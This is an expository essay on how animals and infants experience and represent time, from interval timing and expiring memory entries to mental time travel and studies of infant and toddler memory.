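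On the extensional model, which Dainton prefers, an experience takes time. A listener hears one note as following another because both belong to one experience, which lasts about as long as the notes do. Bertrand Russell proposed that neighbouring experiences overlap. If only two notes fit into one experience, the listener hears the first with the second and then the second with the third. She still hears the second note only once, because hearing it is a single event that belongs to both experiences.

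The model, on which experience simply unfolds alongside events, has trouble with illusions in which later events change how earlier ones feel. In the "cutaneous rabbit", experimenters deliver five quick taps at the wrist, five further up the arm and five at the elbow. People feel an evenly spaced run of taps from wrist to elbow. The second tap feels as if it came from above the wrist, although no tap had yet landed there. Dainton suggests that the brain waits briefly and settles on one version before producing any experience. Rick Grush, who favours a retentional theory, replies that all perception would then have to be delayed.

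Hoerl, in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, finds it surprisingly difficult to say exactly what distinguishes the models. The choice may not matter much for minds without language, because none of the models makes awareness of change depend on words or a concept of the past. Even the cinematic model requires only memory of a moment ago. But philosophers support these models mainly by describing adult experience, so extending them to babies requires further argument.

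### Timing and expectation

Babies and animals can't tell us how a melody sounds to them, so we have to rely on their behaviour and brain activity. Many animals can time intervals. A rat that has learned to expect food 30 seconds after a light comes on presses a lever more and more often as the moment approaches. If no food comes, its pressing peaks at around the usual time and then falls off. Goldfish trained to expect a shock after a light become more active around the time the shock is due, even when none comes. Rats can estimate an interval of about 40 seconds even with their entire cortex removed.

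When an animal times intervals, the spread of its estimates grows in proportion to the interval, a pattern called the scalar property. If the spread is 20 per cent, the animal will typically be out by about 2 seconds when timing 10 seconds, and by about 12 when timing 60. The proportion is only roughly constant, and James already knew of human experiments in which it varied with the length of the interval.

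If the brain counted pulses separated by randomly varying gaps, many of the variations would cancel out over a long interval, so the spread would grow only with the square root of the interval. Between 10 seconds and 60 it would rise from 2 seconds to about 4.9, not to 12. The error must therefore affect the interval as a whole. "Internal clock" models, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Time Perception* describes as a notable development in the field, can allow for this. In one well-known version, the animal compares its current count with a count stored from earlier occasions. If the stored count is 20 per cent too high, the animal will be 2 seconds late at 10 seconds and 12 seconds late at 60.

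An animal can use such a clock without any idea of the past. The level of sand in an hourglass depends on how long ago someone turned it over, but that level is part of the hourglass's present state. Similarly, a rat could press the lever when its current count comes close to the stored one, without thinking back to when the light came on.

Expectation can be just as simple. *Temporal-difference learning*, a standard theory of how animals learn from rewards, assigns each situation a value V, which estimates how much reward will follow. When one situation gives way to the next, the learner computes an error:

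δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. δ is positive if things have turned out better than expected and negative if they have turned out worse. The learner then adjusts V(now) by some fraction of δ.

Suppose a monkey always gets a drop of juice two seconds after a tone. Let the juice be worth 1 and let γ be 1. At first every V is 0, so when the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After many trials, V just before the juice has risen to 1, so the juice no longer produces an error (δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0). If the experimenter then leaves out the juice, no reward arrives and none is expected later, so δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this, firing less than usual at about the time the expected juice fails to come.

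The −1 registers a disappointed expectation, but nothing in the calculation represents a date. V(now) is the learner's present value, and it could be the same whether the juice it was learned from came yesterday or last year. If the learner corrects V by a tenth of the error, V falls from 1 to 0.9, and no record remains of the occasion when the juice didn't come. The learner does have to distinguish one second after the tone from two, but a running count like the rat's would be enough for that. Associative accounts of animal planning rely on learning of this general kind. A negative δ need not *feel* like disappointment, since a pocket calculator can compute it.

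Newborns' brains respond late to tones that break a familiar pattern, which suggests that they are also sensitive to patterns in time. To respond this way, a newborn's brain must keep some trace of the most recent tones and of how such runs usually end. It is less clear whether the brain anticipates the ending, since it might only compare each run with earlier ones once the run is complete. We would expect this response if newborns heard the tones as Husserl described, but a brain that merely stored and compared sounds could also produce it.

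### Perceiving which came first

An animal could time intervals and have expectations using only its current count and current values. Viera and Margolis (2019) argue in *Animals are not cognitively stuck in time* that perceiving the order of events takes more. They disagree with Hoerl and McCormack (2019), who argue in *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time* that animals only keep a model of the present up to date.

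Viera and Margolis start from a 2006 experiment by Stetson and colleagues, in which people pressed a button and a light flashed about 35 milliseconds later. At first, subjects reliably saw the flash as coming after the press. The experimenters then lengthened the delay to 135 milliseconds until the subjects adapted. When the delay went back to 35 milliseconds, subjects reliably saw the flash as coming *before* they pressed the button.

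The press and the flash had the same timing in both cases, so perceived order can't simply copy the order in which signals arrive. Viera and Margolis think the brain has to work out the order of events in the world, because light and sound travel at different speeds and the senses take different amounts of time to process them. Animals face the same problem. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, still time very short intervals well, so this ability does not seem to depend on mental time travel. Studies of order perception in rats, macaques and starlings had also given results much like those in humans. In one, *Audiovisual Temporal Processing and Synchrony Perception in the Rat* (2017), rats learned to report whether a sound or a light came first. But Viera and Margolis acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether animals' perception of order was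 flexible in the way ours is.

Al-youzbaki, Schormans and Allman (2023), in *Past and present experience shifts audiovisual temporal perception in rats*, have since done something close to the missing test. They trained ten rats to go to the left feeder if a burst of noise came before a flash of light, and to the right feeder if the flash came first. Before each test, the rats spent six minutes in a different chamber, exposed to 360 pairs of noise and flash. The researchers then found the timing at which a rat was equally likely to choose either feeder. After simultaneous pairs, the flash led by about 2 milliseconds at this point. The noise led by 13.5 milliseconds after pairs in which it had led by 160, and the flash led by 14.3 milliseconds after pairs in which it had led by 160.

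Rats that had just heard the noise come first many times were more likely to treat a simultaneous noise and flash as "flash first". This shift was small, but of the same kind as in the button experiment. Twelve rats that had learned to report whether the noise and flash were simultaneous showed a similar shift. A habit of going to one feeder can't explain these results, because the rats made no choices during the exposure.

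Al-youzbaki and colleagues also found that rats doing the order task were more likely to answer "flash first" right after a trial in which the noise had led, and "noise first" right after one in which the flash had led. This is weaker evidence, because the rats may just have tended to switch feeders. Such a tendency would explain why the effect did not appear in the simultaneity task, where the same feeder was correct for noise-first and flash-first pairs.

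The exposure results support the prediction that animals' perception of order is flexible, but they don't settle whether rats represent one event as earlier than another. Exposure to early noises might slow the brain's processing of noise relative to light. The two signals would then reach some later stage in a different order, and a rat that responded only to their order of arrival there would behave the same way as one that represented one event as earlier. The rat may treat "flash first" as just a pattern that means food on the right. But adjusting for delays in the senses is useful because it helps an animal get the order of outside events right, and an animal that does this is at least tracking a relation in time. Viera and Margolis claim only this kind of representation for animals, not full reasoning about moments in time.

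The dog with the abscess may feel each throb as following the last, and it may flinch just before it bites down on the bad side. It can do both without thinking that the tooth hurt yesterday. Yesterday's pain is far outside even James's 12-second present. That pain may have taught the dog to chew on the other side, but this kind of learning doesn't include a memory of when the pain happened.

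## What does it take to represent the past as past or the future as future?

A woman with a toothache can learn to chew on her good side, as a dog can, but she can also think that the tooth was fine on Sunday, that it started to hurt on Monday, and that the dentist will have treated it by Friday evening. Before asking whether any animal or baby has thoughts like these, we need to know what they involve and how much a creature could do without them.

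Suppose that on Monday a bird hides worms in a log and nuts under a stone. It prefers worms, but they rot after about three days, while nuts keep for months. If the bird gets hungry on Tuesday, it flies to the log, but by Friday it flies to the stone instead, even though it hasn't been back to the log and can't see or smell the worms from a distance. Experiments with scrub-jays have had much the same design.

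At least three possible explanations fit the bird's choice of the stone on Friday. The bird may have an *expiring entry* in a kind of map of its surroundings, where an internal clock changes the worms in the log from good to rotten after three days. It may have a *record of elapsed time*, so that it represents having put worms in the log four days ago and treats anything that old as rotten. Or it may have a *remembered event*, and think back to the morning it hid the worms.

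### Temporal updating and temporal reasoning

In *Thinking in and about time*, Hoerl and McCormack (2018) distinguish two systems for dealing with time, temporal updating and temporal reasoning. Temporal updating evolved earlier and appears first in childhood. Temporal reasoning develops gradually in children, and adults use both systems. Hoerl and McCormack argue that other animals have only temporal updating and manage with mechanisms such as expiring entries.

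The updating system keeps a single model of how things are and changes it when new information arrives. The model covers places that the animal can't currently perceive, which is why the bird can fly straight to a log on the other side of the wood. When the bird hides its worms in the log, "log: empty" becomes "log: worms". If the bird later finds that a squirrel has taken them, the entry goes back to "log: empty", and nothing in the model shows that the log ever held worms. The bird doesn't represent the change, because to do that it would have to represent how things were as well as how they are.

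An entry can also change without new information from outside. A timer that starts when the bird hides the worms can switch the entry from "good worms" to "rotten worms" after three days. Like an hourglass, the timer relies only on its present state, so the bird needs no idea of when it hid the worms.

A creature with such a system can do much that looks like thinking about time. It can return to food that is out of sight and stop returning when the food has spoiled. It can come back to a feeding place at the same hour each day, perhaps by associating food with the position of the sun. It can also learn from experience, since temporal-difference learning works by overwriting too.

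Temporal reasoning requires a mind to represent other times as well as the present, including their order and their relation to now. "The tooth is fine" and "the tooth hurts" contradict each other, so a mind that models only the present must replace one with the other. A person who can reason about time can accept both by assigning one to Sunday and the other to Wednesday.

The difference matters most when someone learns of events out of order. Suppose the woman puts her painkillers in a drawer on Tuesday, and on Wednesday her husband mentions that he moved them to the bathroom on Monday. If she only overwrote her model with the latest news, she would look in the bathroom. She looks in the drawer because she understands that his move came before hers. Psychologists give young children puzzles like this because a child who only updates should get them wrong.

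Hoerl and McCormack argue that temporal updating explains what animals do more simply than temporal reasoning would, so we have no grounds for crediting animals with anything more. They do not have an experiment in which animals try to reason about time and fail in every case. Povinelli, Glorioso and colleagues (2019) agree that there is no evidence of temporal reasoning in animals. But an argument from simplicity can show only that we lack a reason to believe that the bird remembers Monday, even if it does.

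### Four ways to represent when

It is also unclear what a bird must do to count as representing *when* it hid the worms. Latham, Miller and Pedersen (2024), in *Mental time travel in animals*, complain that researchers often debate whether animals can represent when something happened without first settling what that means. They distinguish four ways of doing it.

One way to represent an event as past or future is to represent how long ago it happened or how long it will be until it happens. The woman may know that her toothache started two days ago. The bird represents time in this way if it keeps a record of elapsed time.

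Another is to represent an event's place among other events. The woman may remember that the pain started after she bit on an olive stone and before her sister rang, but have no idea how long ago any of this was. Latham and colleagues include closeness and betweenness here as well as order.

A creature may also place events on a timeline. A patient who wakes in hospital may know that she lost a tooth on 3 May and that her sister got married on 8 May, five days later. If she doesn't know today's date, she can't work out how long ago either event was. The psychologist Teresa McCormack has described a more demanding kind of timeline, on which times are like slots that different events could have filled. Someone who thinks of time this way can consider that the wedding might have been on 3 May.

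Finally, a creature may represent an event simply as past or as future. A patient may feel relieved that a painful tooth extraction is over without thinking about its date, how long ago it was, or what else happened around then.

Judging how long ago events happened and working out how they relate to each other in time are, at least in principle, separate abilities, and children may acquire them separately. McCormack and Hoerl have argued that four-year-olds can often do the first before they can do the second.

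A food-storing bird mainly needs to know how long ago it hid its worms, because knowing only that it hid them in the past, or just after a hailstorm, would not tell it whether they were still good to eat. We should therefore expect evolution to have given such birds a way of keeping track of elapsed time, whether or not they can also represent an event as past or relate it to other events.

But a creature can keep track of elapsed time without representing it. As Latham and colleagues define it, a creature represents how long ago an event happened only if it brings back its earlier representation of the event together with some marker of its distance in time. A fading memory trace could track elapsed time without this. William Roberts and others suggested in 2008 that rats keep track of time using such traces and internal counters. Their proposal does not require the rat to bring back the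 event, and neither does an expiring entry.

### Times that repeat and times that don't

A hibernating animal may behave differently in winter and in spring without distinguishing one winter from another. Campbell (2006), in *Ordinary Thinking about Time*, calls this way of thinking "phase time" and believes it is ubiquitous in animals. Phase time requires more than a biological clock, since a sunflower seed may germinate in the right season without representing it. An animal that represents phases can use them to plan, as honeybees apparently did when they gathered on the balcony of a man named Forel at the hour when he served breakfast.

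Phases form a circle. Morning comes before afternoon, afternoon before night, and night before morning. So if one phase comes before a second, and the second before a third, we can't infer that the first comes before the third. If we could, morning would come before itself. Times as we ordinarily think of them form a line, and each happens only once.

According to Campbell, a creature with only phase time could still have words, or something like words, for "now", "in a little while" and even "already", but it would lack a genuine past tense. His example is having marmalade at breakfast. I may not be able to affect tomorrow's weather any more than yesterday's, but I can generally choose what I have for breakfast. The only reason I can't change whether I had marmalade yesterday is that yesterday is past. A creature with only phase time can't have this thought. It can represent having marmalade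 at ten in the morning, which it can still bring about, but it can't single out the ten o'clock that it can no longer affect.

The food-storing bird shows that animals need to track more than the phase of the day. A daily clock reads the same on Friday morning as it did on Monday morning, so the bird can't use it to work out that its worms have gone off. It could use a timer, because a timer measures an interval. But a timer that has run for four days doesn't give the bird the idea of an unrepeatable Monday either, because the timer can start again if the bird hides more worms in the log next week.

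Phases can also represent more when a creature has several clocks. Crystal reviews a proposal by Randy Gallistel that animals have many biological oscillators with a wide range of periods, and that a snapshot of all their phases can represent when an event occurred. A clock with a period of 24 hours returns to the same phase every day. Add one with a period of 25 hours, and the same pair of phases recurs only every 600 hours, or 25 days. With enough clocks, no combination would recur in the animal's lifetime, so each event could in principle have its own time stamp. Campbell could reply that the animal would still need to understand that the stamps put events in order, and that events with earlier stamps are beyond its control. That seems right, but representing cycles is closer to representing linear time than his example of the seasons suggests.

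Young children may represent time in another way, which Campbell calls "script time". A child who knows the evening routine can represent that the bath comes after supper and before the story. She may have another script for visits to the doctor. Events have an order within each script, but the child can't ask whether a particular bath came before a particular visit to the doctor.

McCormack and Hoerl once proposed that such a child lacks the ability to relate different viewpoints in time, and so cannot understand that today's bath will be past from tomorrow's point of view. Campbell objects that someone with a single script for the whole day could do something very similar. She could understand that supper is still to come from the viewpoint of the afternoon and is over by bedtime, without distinguishing today from yesterday.

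He thinks the bird lacks an understanding of how objects carry the effects of what happens to them. If someone lights an oil heater in the garden and brings it indoors, the room gets warmer. We understand that lighting it outside made a difference inside because the heater that was there then is the same one that is here now. To think this, we have to relate an earlier time to a later one, and phases and separate scripts are not enough for that. The bird might learn that old worms are bad without such an understanding, but it would need one to grasp that these worms are bad because they have been lying in the log since Monday.

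### Being aware of an event as past

Someone who remembers on Wednesday how things were on Monday occupies, in a sense, two points of view. In *The recursive grammar of mental time travel*, Redshaw (2024) ranks thoughts about time by how many such points of view are nested inside one another.

At level 0 there is no mental time travel, and the mind deals with past or possible events without being aware of them as past or future. Someone reading a dull book may start thinking about last night's dinner while her eyes carry on down the page, without noticing that her mind has wandered. In rodents, cells in the hippocampus run through the animal's past and possible routes about ten times as fast as it would travel them, and we need not suppose that the animal is aware of this as a journey into the past or future. Redshaw puts temporal updating at level 0.

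Ordinary episodic memory and foresight are at level 1. Redshaw writes them as {present{past}} and {present{future}}. The outer brackets stand for the point of view from which someone is thinking and the inner ones for the time that she is thinking about. A plural, as in {present{futures}}, means that she considers alternatives and understands that only one of them can happen. Higher levels add further brackets:

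| Level | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {present{past}} | She remembers the pain on Monday night. |
| 1 | {present{futures}} | She imagines Friday with a filling and Friday with an extraction. |
| 2 | {present{past{future}}} | She remembers that on Monday she planned to ring the dentist. |
| 2 | {present{past{futures}}} | She thinks that if she had rung on Monday, she might be out of pain by now. |
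| 3 | {present{futures{past{futures}}}} | She wonders whether to cancel, and foresees wishing that she hadn't. |

Redshaw thinks that people rarely go beyond level 3, because thoughts at higher levels are hard to keep track of and bring little benefit. Level 3 is useful because someone who can anticipate regret may avoid the choice that would cause it. Children first show compelling evidence of {present{futures}} at about four, of {present{past{futures}}} at about six, and of {present{futures{past{futures}}}} at about eight. But Redshaw admits that someone who foresees regret may not go through all these steps. She may just imagine feeling bad on Saturday, or know that she would.

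More fundamentally, Redshaw leaves open what the outer brackets at level 1 mean. They may only be a reminder that everybody who remembers does so in the present, or they may mean that the woman has to *represent* her present mind as representing her past one. If being aware of an event as past requires representing one's own mind, few animals are likely to be capable of even the simplest mental time travel, but if it doesn't, we have less reason to rule them out.

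There is reason to doubt that representing the past as past requires representing one's own mind. A similar doubt arises in the dispute over higher-order theories of consciousness, about whether a pain must come with a representation of oneself as being in pain. The thought "There were worms in the log, and now there aren't" distinguishes the past from the present, but it is about worms, not anyone's mind. Tulving's autonoetic consciousness is more demanding because it is awareness of an event as part of *one's own* past, and it is harder to see how a creature could have that without some idea of itself.

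Philosophers also disagree about what makes a memory seem to be of the past. Latham and colleagues discuss the view that a memory seems past because the person connects it with other memories or with a larger story. On Jordi Fernández's view, part of what a memory represents is that it comes from an earlier experience. A bird with such a memory would represent a state of its own mind, though not through a separate thought about that state. It would not have to represent how long ago the experience was or what came before it.

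Redshaw describes an unpublished study in which Schidelko and colleagues gave three- to eight-year-olds tests of mental time travel at levels 1 to 3, as well as tests of reasoning about what one person thinks about another's thoughts. Children tended to pass each set of tests in the expected order, and the fit was slightly better for mental time travel, with a coefficient of 0.72 against 0.66. But children's performance on one set was only weakly related to their performance on the other at the same level. We might have expected a stronger relation if both sets required one general ability to represent minds within minds. This is weak evidence against such an ability, because each set also depends on abilities that the other does not.

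### The hummingbird

The most direct challenge to Hoerl and McCormack's account is that some animals learn how long to wait. It is easy to suppose that a timer changes "good worms" to "rotten worms" after three days if the bird is born with the timer already set. But hummingbirds, for example, learn how quickly different types of flower refill with nectar, and time their visits accordingly.

Pan and Carruthers, in *No doing without time*, ask how an updating system, which keeps a model of the world but doesn't represent time, could learn when a flower will have refilled. A hummingbird drains a flower and enters it in its model as empty. After 20 clicks of its internal clock, it happens to return, finds the flower full and drains it again. After another 10 clicks, it returns and finds almost nothing. If the bird can represent time, it can store the information that the flower takes between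 10 and 20 clicks to refill. If it can't, the entry must come to change from "empty" to "full" once significantly more than 15 clicks have passed, and after a different number for another type of flower. Pan and Carruthers say they have no idea how this is supposed to happen.

Hoerl and McCormack might answer that the bird adjusts a setting. Draining the flower starts a timer. If the bird finds nectar after 20 clicks and none after 10, its brain adjusts the setting so that the entry changes somewhere between the two. The bird doesn't need to think about its earlier visits for this to happen. But the setting is a stored, learned length of time that guides what the bird does, so it is hard to deny that it represents time in some sense.

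An animal foraging in a berry patch has to decide when to leave for another. Foraging theorists assume that it compares its present rate of return with the average rate elsewhere, allowing for the journey. An animal that has found 12 berries in the last four minutes is getting three a minute, so it should usually stay if the average elsewhere is two. Pan and Carruthers point out that a rate is a quantity divided by a time, and that animals can be extraordinarily good at estimating rates. An animal's brain must therefore combine something that stands for the amount of food with something that stands for the time spent.

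These examples count against the claim that animals represent nothing about time. So does the rats' perception of whether a flash or a noise came first, which Viera and Margolis made a prediction about. But representing how long something takes is different from representing when it happens. Someone can know that an egg takes six minutes to boil without remembering boiling one, and the fact would be just as useful to her if she had no idea of last week or next week. Similarly, the hummingbird may know that this type of flower takes between 10 and 20 clicks to refill. Hoerl and McCormack can accept this and still deny that the bird represents its last visit as past.

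Hoerl and McCormack also support the two-system view by arguing that it might explain a familiar confusion in adults. Most of us think of the present as special and feel that time passes, yet we also think of the present as one time among many. On their account, temporal updating produces the first thought and temporal reasoning produces the second. Pan and Carruthers reply that temporal reasoning could produce both. An agent has to act in the present and can affect the future but not the past, so it helps to give the present special weight. If they are right, the confusion is not evidence that adults have a separate system that represents only the present.

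### Remembering an event without its time

Neither an updated model nor a stored interval is a memory of an event, but an animal might remember an event and still have little grasp of time. In *Events, narratives and memory* (2016), the philosopher Nazim Keven distinguishes event memory from episodic memory. He describes event memory as a perceptual system that serves short-term goals. In episodic memory, narratives bind event memories into a whole with a temporal and causal order. The bird might then have an event memory of pushing worms into the log without connecting it to what happened before or afterwards. Such a memory would be more than an entry in a model of the present but less than temporal reasoning, so it seems to fall between Hoerl and McCormack's two systems.

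Phillips, in *What has episodic memory got to do with space and time?*, notes that many philosophers think episodic memory must represent something about space or time, such as when the event took place. *Remembering events and representing time* argues that episodic memory is memory for events, not for the times they occupy, and can therefore occur without an understanding of time. On this view, the bird could remember hiding the worms even if it had no concept of the day on which it hid them.

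Campbell doubts that this would be a memory of a particular event. People often can't say when something happened, but they understand that there was some time at which it did. A creature with only phase time doesn't understand even that. If such a bird has an image of worms going into a log, what makes this an image of Monday's worms rather than of what generally happens when the bird hides worms? One answer is that Monday's worms caused the image. This would make it a memory *from* Monday, which may be enough for some purposes. But it doesn't show that the bird takes the image to be of one occasion, which Campbell requires.

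Whatever the answer, an event memory would not explain why the bird goes to the stone on Friday. A vivid memory of hiding the worms would help only if the bird could also tell that it had hidden them too long ago, and if it can tell that, it doesn't need the vivid memory.

### Facts and standards

Latham and colleagues think Hoerl and McCormack's argument from simplicity depends on how much we require of the bird. On what they call a strict view, a creature represents "when" in the sense needed for mental time travel only if it uses all four kinds of representation. A midway view requires at least two, and a liberal view requires only one, which can be any of the four.

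On the liberal view, the bird needs only to represent how long ago it hid the worms. Hoerl and McCormack already grant it a representation of worms in the log and a clock that has been running since it put them there, so it would need only one more representation that combines the two. Latham and colleagues argue that this requires no new mechanism, so the expiring entry is hardly simpler than the record of elapsed time. On a strict view, the bird would have to do much more, and the argument from simplicity would keep its force. But Hoerl and McCormack would then be trying to prove more than they need, since they deny that animals represent "when" in any sense, and a strict view would exclude even an animal that failed to represent it in only one sense.

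Latham and colleagues also argue that Hoerl and McCormack are already committed to the view that some animals represent the future. A jay that has had its fill of nuts may still store nuts in a place where it will later want them. They argue that if the jay represents both that it prefers raisins and that it prefers nuts, it must mark one of these preferences as future, or it would not know which to act on. This argument is less convincing, because the jay may have learned that this is a good place to store nuts, as Hoerl and McCormack suggest, and it could learn that without representing any of its preferences.

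They prefer the liberal view because it lets us think of mental time travel as something that evolved by degrees and that different animals do in different ways. A bird might be good at judging how long ago it did something but have no timeline, and another animal might have a timeline but be bad at judging how long ago things happened. But we can say all this by listing which of the four representations each animal has, without deciding whether to call any of them mental time travel. The liberal view also concerns only the representation of "when", so a bird that met its standard would still need whatever else mental time travel requires. A bare record that worms went into the log four days ago might even belong at Redshaw's level 0, if the bird had no awareness of that event as past.

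Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strict the criteria should be. This is largely true of whether learning a refill time counts as representing time, whether an isolated event memory counts as episodic, and how many of the four representations mental time travel requires. More experiments on hummingbirds won't settle these questions. Whether awareness of an event as past involves representing one's own mind depends partly on what we mean by "awareness", but it also depends on how human memory works, so evidence could bear on it.

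An experiment could test whether the bird has an expiring entry or a record of elapsed time. Suppose that on Tuesday, after hiding its worms, the bird discovers somewhere else that worms rot within a day in this week's heat. On Wednesday its own worms are two days old. If hiding them set a timer to change the entry after three days, the bird will fly to the log and find the worms rotten. If it has kept a record of how long ago it hid them, it can apply what it has just learned and go to the stone.

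Hoerl and McCormack could say that the discovery resets the timer. But to reset it correctly, the bird's brain would have to combine how long the timer had run, what was in the log, and how long such food now lasts. That combination is very close to the representation Latham and colleagues describe. A correct reset would still not show that the bird remembered hiding the worms, because a running count and a new shelf life would be enough for it to go to the stone.

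## What do infants remember before they can speak?

A girl who had an injection at her one-year check-up may cry three months later when her father carries her into the same clinic. She may remember the injection, or she may only have learned that the clinic is a place where people hurt her. Similarly, the food-storing bird could find its worms without thinking back to the day it hid them. The girl can't tell us what she remembers, and by the time she can, she will probably have forgotten the clinic. Most adults' earliest memories are from age three or four. Freud called the lack of earlier memories *infantile amnesia*.

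### Kicking and looking

The psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier devised a memory test for babies only a few months old. An experimenter runs a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot, so that the mobile moves whenever the baby kicks. Within minutes most babies kick far more than at first. After a delay, the experimenter puts the baby back under the mobile with the ribbon disconnected. A baby who still kicks more than she did before the training has remembered something about it.

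At three months, babies typically remember for about a week, and at six months for about two. A baby who fails the test may still have the memory. In 1980, Rovee-Collier and her colleagues reported that three-month-olds who would otherwise have forgotten the mobile kicked again if they had briefly seen it moving the day before the test.

The babies' memories may be quite general. Each baby has had plenty of practice, so she could learn that kicking moves the mobile without remembering any particular occasion, just as a rat can learn when to press a lever.

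Other tests measure how long babies look at things. In one, a researcher shows a baby a picture and later shows it again beside a new one. If babies reliably look longer at either picture, they must be able to tell which one they have seen before. This test can detect memory of something a baby has seen only once. But the baby doesn't have to bring the picture to mind, since it is in front of her and need only seem familiar. Adults often find a face familiar without knowing where they have seen it.

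Looking towards something before it appears takes more than finding it familiar. *Development of long-term event memory in preverbal infants* describes a film in which two people pick up bananas, lights flash above two doors, and King Kong comes out of one of them. When infants over 18 months watched the film a second time, they looked towards that door before he appeared. But the paper notes that memory can guide people's eyes without their being aware of it, so the infants may not have consciously recalled the first viewing.

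### Imitating

In the 1980s and 1990s, Patricia Bauer, Andrew Meltzoff and others developed tests in which a child has to repeat something she once saw someone else do. An adult might put a ball in a cup, cover it with a second cup and shake them as a rattle. Weeks later, the experimenter gives the child the ball and cups and watches whether she makes a rattle. The objects can remind her, but she has to supply the actions herself. In 1995, Laraine McDonough and colleagues found that adults with amnesia failed a version of this test, which suggests that the test requires more than the kind of memory involved in skills and habits.

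Older children remember such sequences for longer. Mooney (2024), in *Episodic Retention in Early Childhood and Hippocampal Contributions*, describes a study in which Bauer compared 16-month-olds and 20-month-olds who had done equally well straight after the demonstration. One month and six months later, the younger children had forgotten more. Since both groups had learned the same amount, the younger children's difficulty must have been in keeping or retrieving it.

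Memory for a sequence also depends on whether its steps have to happen in a particular order. A child can't make the rattle by covering the cup first, so one who remembers what the rattle looked like could work out the order. Other sequences are arbitrary, with no step that has to come before another. At 22 months, children could copy an arbitrary sequence immediately but not after a delay, whereas at 28 months they could still copy it weeks later.

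Nora Newcombe and her colleagues (2014) regard imitation after a delay as the clearest evidence that infants and toddlers have explicit memories, but they note that these memories may be semantic. A child may know how to make a rattle the way an adult knows how to open a bottle of wine, without remembering how she learned it. The fact that she saw the demonstration only once is little evidence that she remembers seeing it, because people often learn a fact from a single conversation and then forget the conversation.

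### Scanning babies while they are awake

In 2025, Tristan Yates, Nick Turk-Browne and colleagues reported in *Science* what happens in babies' brains as they form memories. They scanned 26 awake babies, aged from four months to two years, using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the brain's blood supply. Scanning awake babies is difficult because they move. Yates describes the study in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Episodic-like memory in infancy*.

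The researchers showed the babies unfamiliar pictures of faces, objects and scenes. About a minute later, on average, they showed each picture again beside a new one of the same kind and measured how long the baby looked at each. They intended the delay to be too long for the baby to have simply kept the picture in mind.

The researchers then checked the scans from when each picture first appeared. The hippocampus, especially towards the back, had been more active when a baby first saw a picture that she later looked at for longer than the new one beside it. This difference was larger in babies who more strongly preferred familiar pictures overall.

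The effect was reliable only in babies over a year old. According to ScienceAlert's *Brain scans confirm babies form memories, challenging long-held beliefs*, it appeared in 11 of the 13 babies in that group. The younger babies' visual areas responded to the pictures as reliably as the older ones' did, so poorer scans probably don't fully explain the difference.

Three-month-olds remember the mobile, so memory begins before the first birthday. Younger babies may rely less on the hippocampus, or it may help them in ways this test could not detect. An earlier study by members of the same team found that the hippocampus is already involved when babies as young as three months learn regular patterns. Yates suggests that babies may benefit from learning how things generally go before they store the details of particular events. For example, a baby who doesn't yet know what bath time is usually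 like would struggle to notice what was unusual about one bath.

The study also has a weakness. Babies who have thoroughly taken in a picture often lose interest in it and prefer a new one, so looking longer at the old picture is not the only sign of remembering it. Yates acknowledges that psychologists have traditionally treated a preference for the familiar picture as a sign that the baby took in only part of it. The researchers may therefore have treated some of the pictures the babies knew best as forgotten.

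Turk-Browne concluded that babies can encode episodic memories from around the age of one. Yates more cautiously calls them "episodic-like", since babies can't say whether they consciously remember. The test also covered only memory for single pictures, which is much less than remembering where one saw a picture or what happened next.

Behm, Turk-Browne and Kibbe (2025) argue that episodic-like memory is more common in infancy than psychologists have recognised, because many experiments on other topics depend on it. For example, to show that she understands someone's false belief about where a toy is, a toddler must remember where the toy was when that person last saw it. She has usually seen the events just once, and nobody has told her that they will matter.

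### Remembering where and in what order

The memory of an event normally combines several things, such as a toy, a box and a room. To test whether toddlers could combine these, Newcombe and her colleagues hid one toy in each of two rooms. Both rooms contained the same four boxes, but the toy was in a different box in each. As Mooney recounts, children of 15 to 20 months could remember which boxes had held toys, but not which box went with which room. At 21 to 26 months they could match the boxes to the rooms if the experimenter showed them part of the hidden toy. They could not do this without help until about 34 months.

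Sarah Power and her colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin have studied how long toddlers keep such memories. They furnished a room with things that a child would not come across anywhere else. The institute's *Why You Can’t Remember Being a Toddler* (2026) explains that any later memory of these things would have to come from the child's time in the laboratory. The toddlers were given a version of the Barnes maze, in which a rat or mouse has to learn which of many holes leads to a hiding place. In the toddlers' version, the right place to look for an object depended on the context.

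*Forgotten Beginnings* (Power, 2026) reports that children aged 18 to 24 months learned these combinations and remembered them the next day. The researchers tested them again after one, three or six months, and many still remembered after six. The children differed a great deal, but neither their age nor the length of the delay had a reliable effect. Toddlers may still forget something between the first month and the sixth, since a modest decline could be hard to detect among such large differences. The test on the second day may also have helped the children remember, much as seeing the mobile move helped Rovee-Collier's babies.

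In *Memories in motion*, Werwach, Power and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake that toddlers make. Some toddlers choose a place that would have been right in the other context, which means they have kept part of the memory. Others choose a place that was never right. The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 104 toddlers as they moved freely around the room. Slow rhythms were weaker before correct choices than before mistakes, both a day after learning and one to three months later.

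Toddlers find order harder to remember than place. Mooney and colleagues taught two-year-olds tablet games that involved moving three characters to particular places in a particular order. The children remembered the places better than the order when tested immediately, 20 minutes later and a week later.

The researchers then played the song to 48 of the children while they slept in a scanner at night. Children whose hippocampus responded more strongly to the song they had learned than to a new one tended to remember the order better. The researchers found no such relation for places. The correlation links the hippocampus to memory for order, but it doesn't show that the sleeping children were reliving the game.

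### Why early memories disappear

Toddlers can remember a hiding place for six months, so it is puzzling that adults remember nothing from the same age. Simcock and Hayne (2002), in *Breaking the Barrier?*, note that studies of ordinary adults have found no evidence for Freud's idea that people repress their early memories because the memories are so emotionally charged. Many people's earliest memories are emotionally neutral, and the events they remember follow no obvious pattern.

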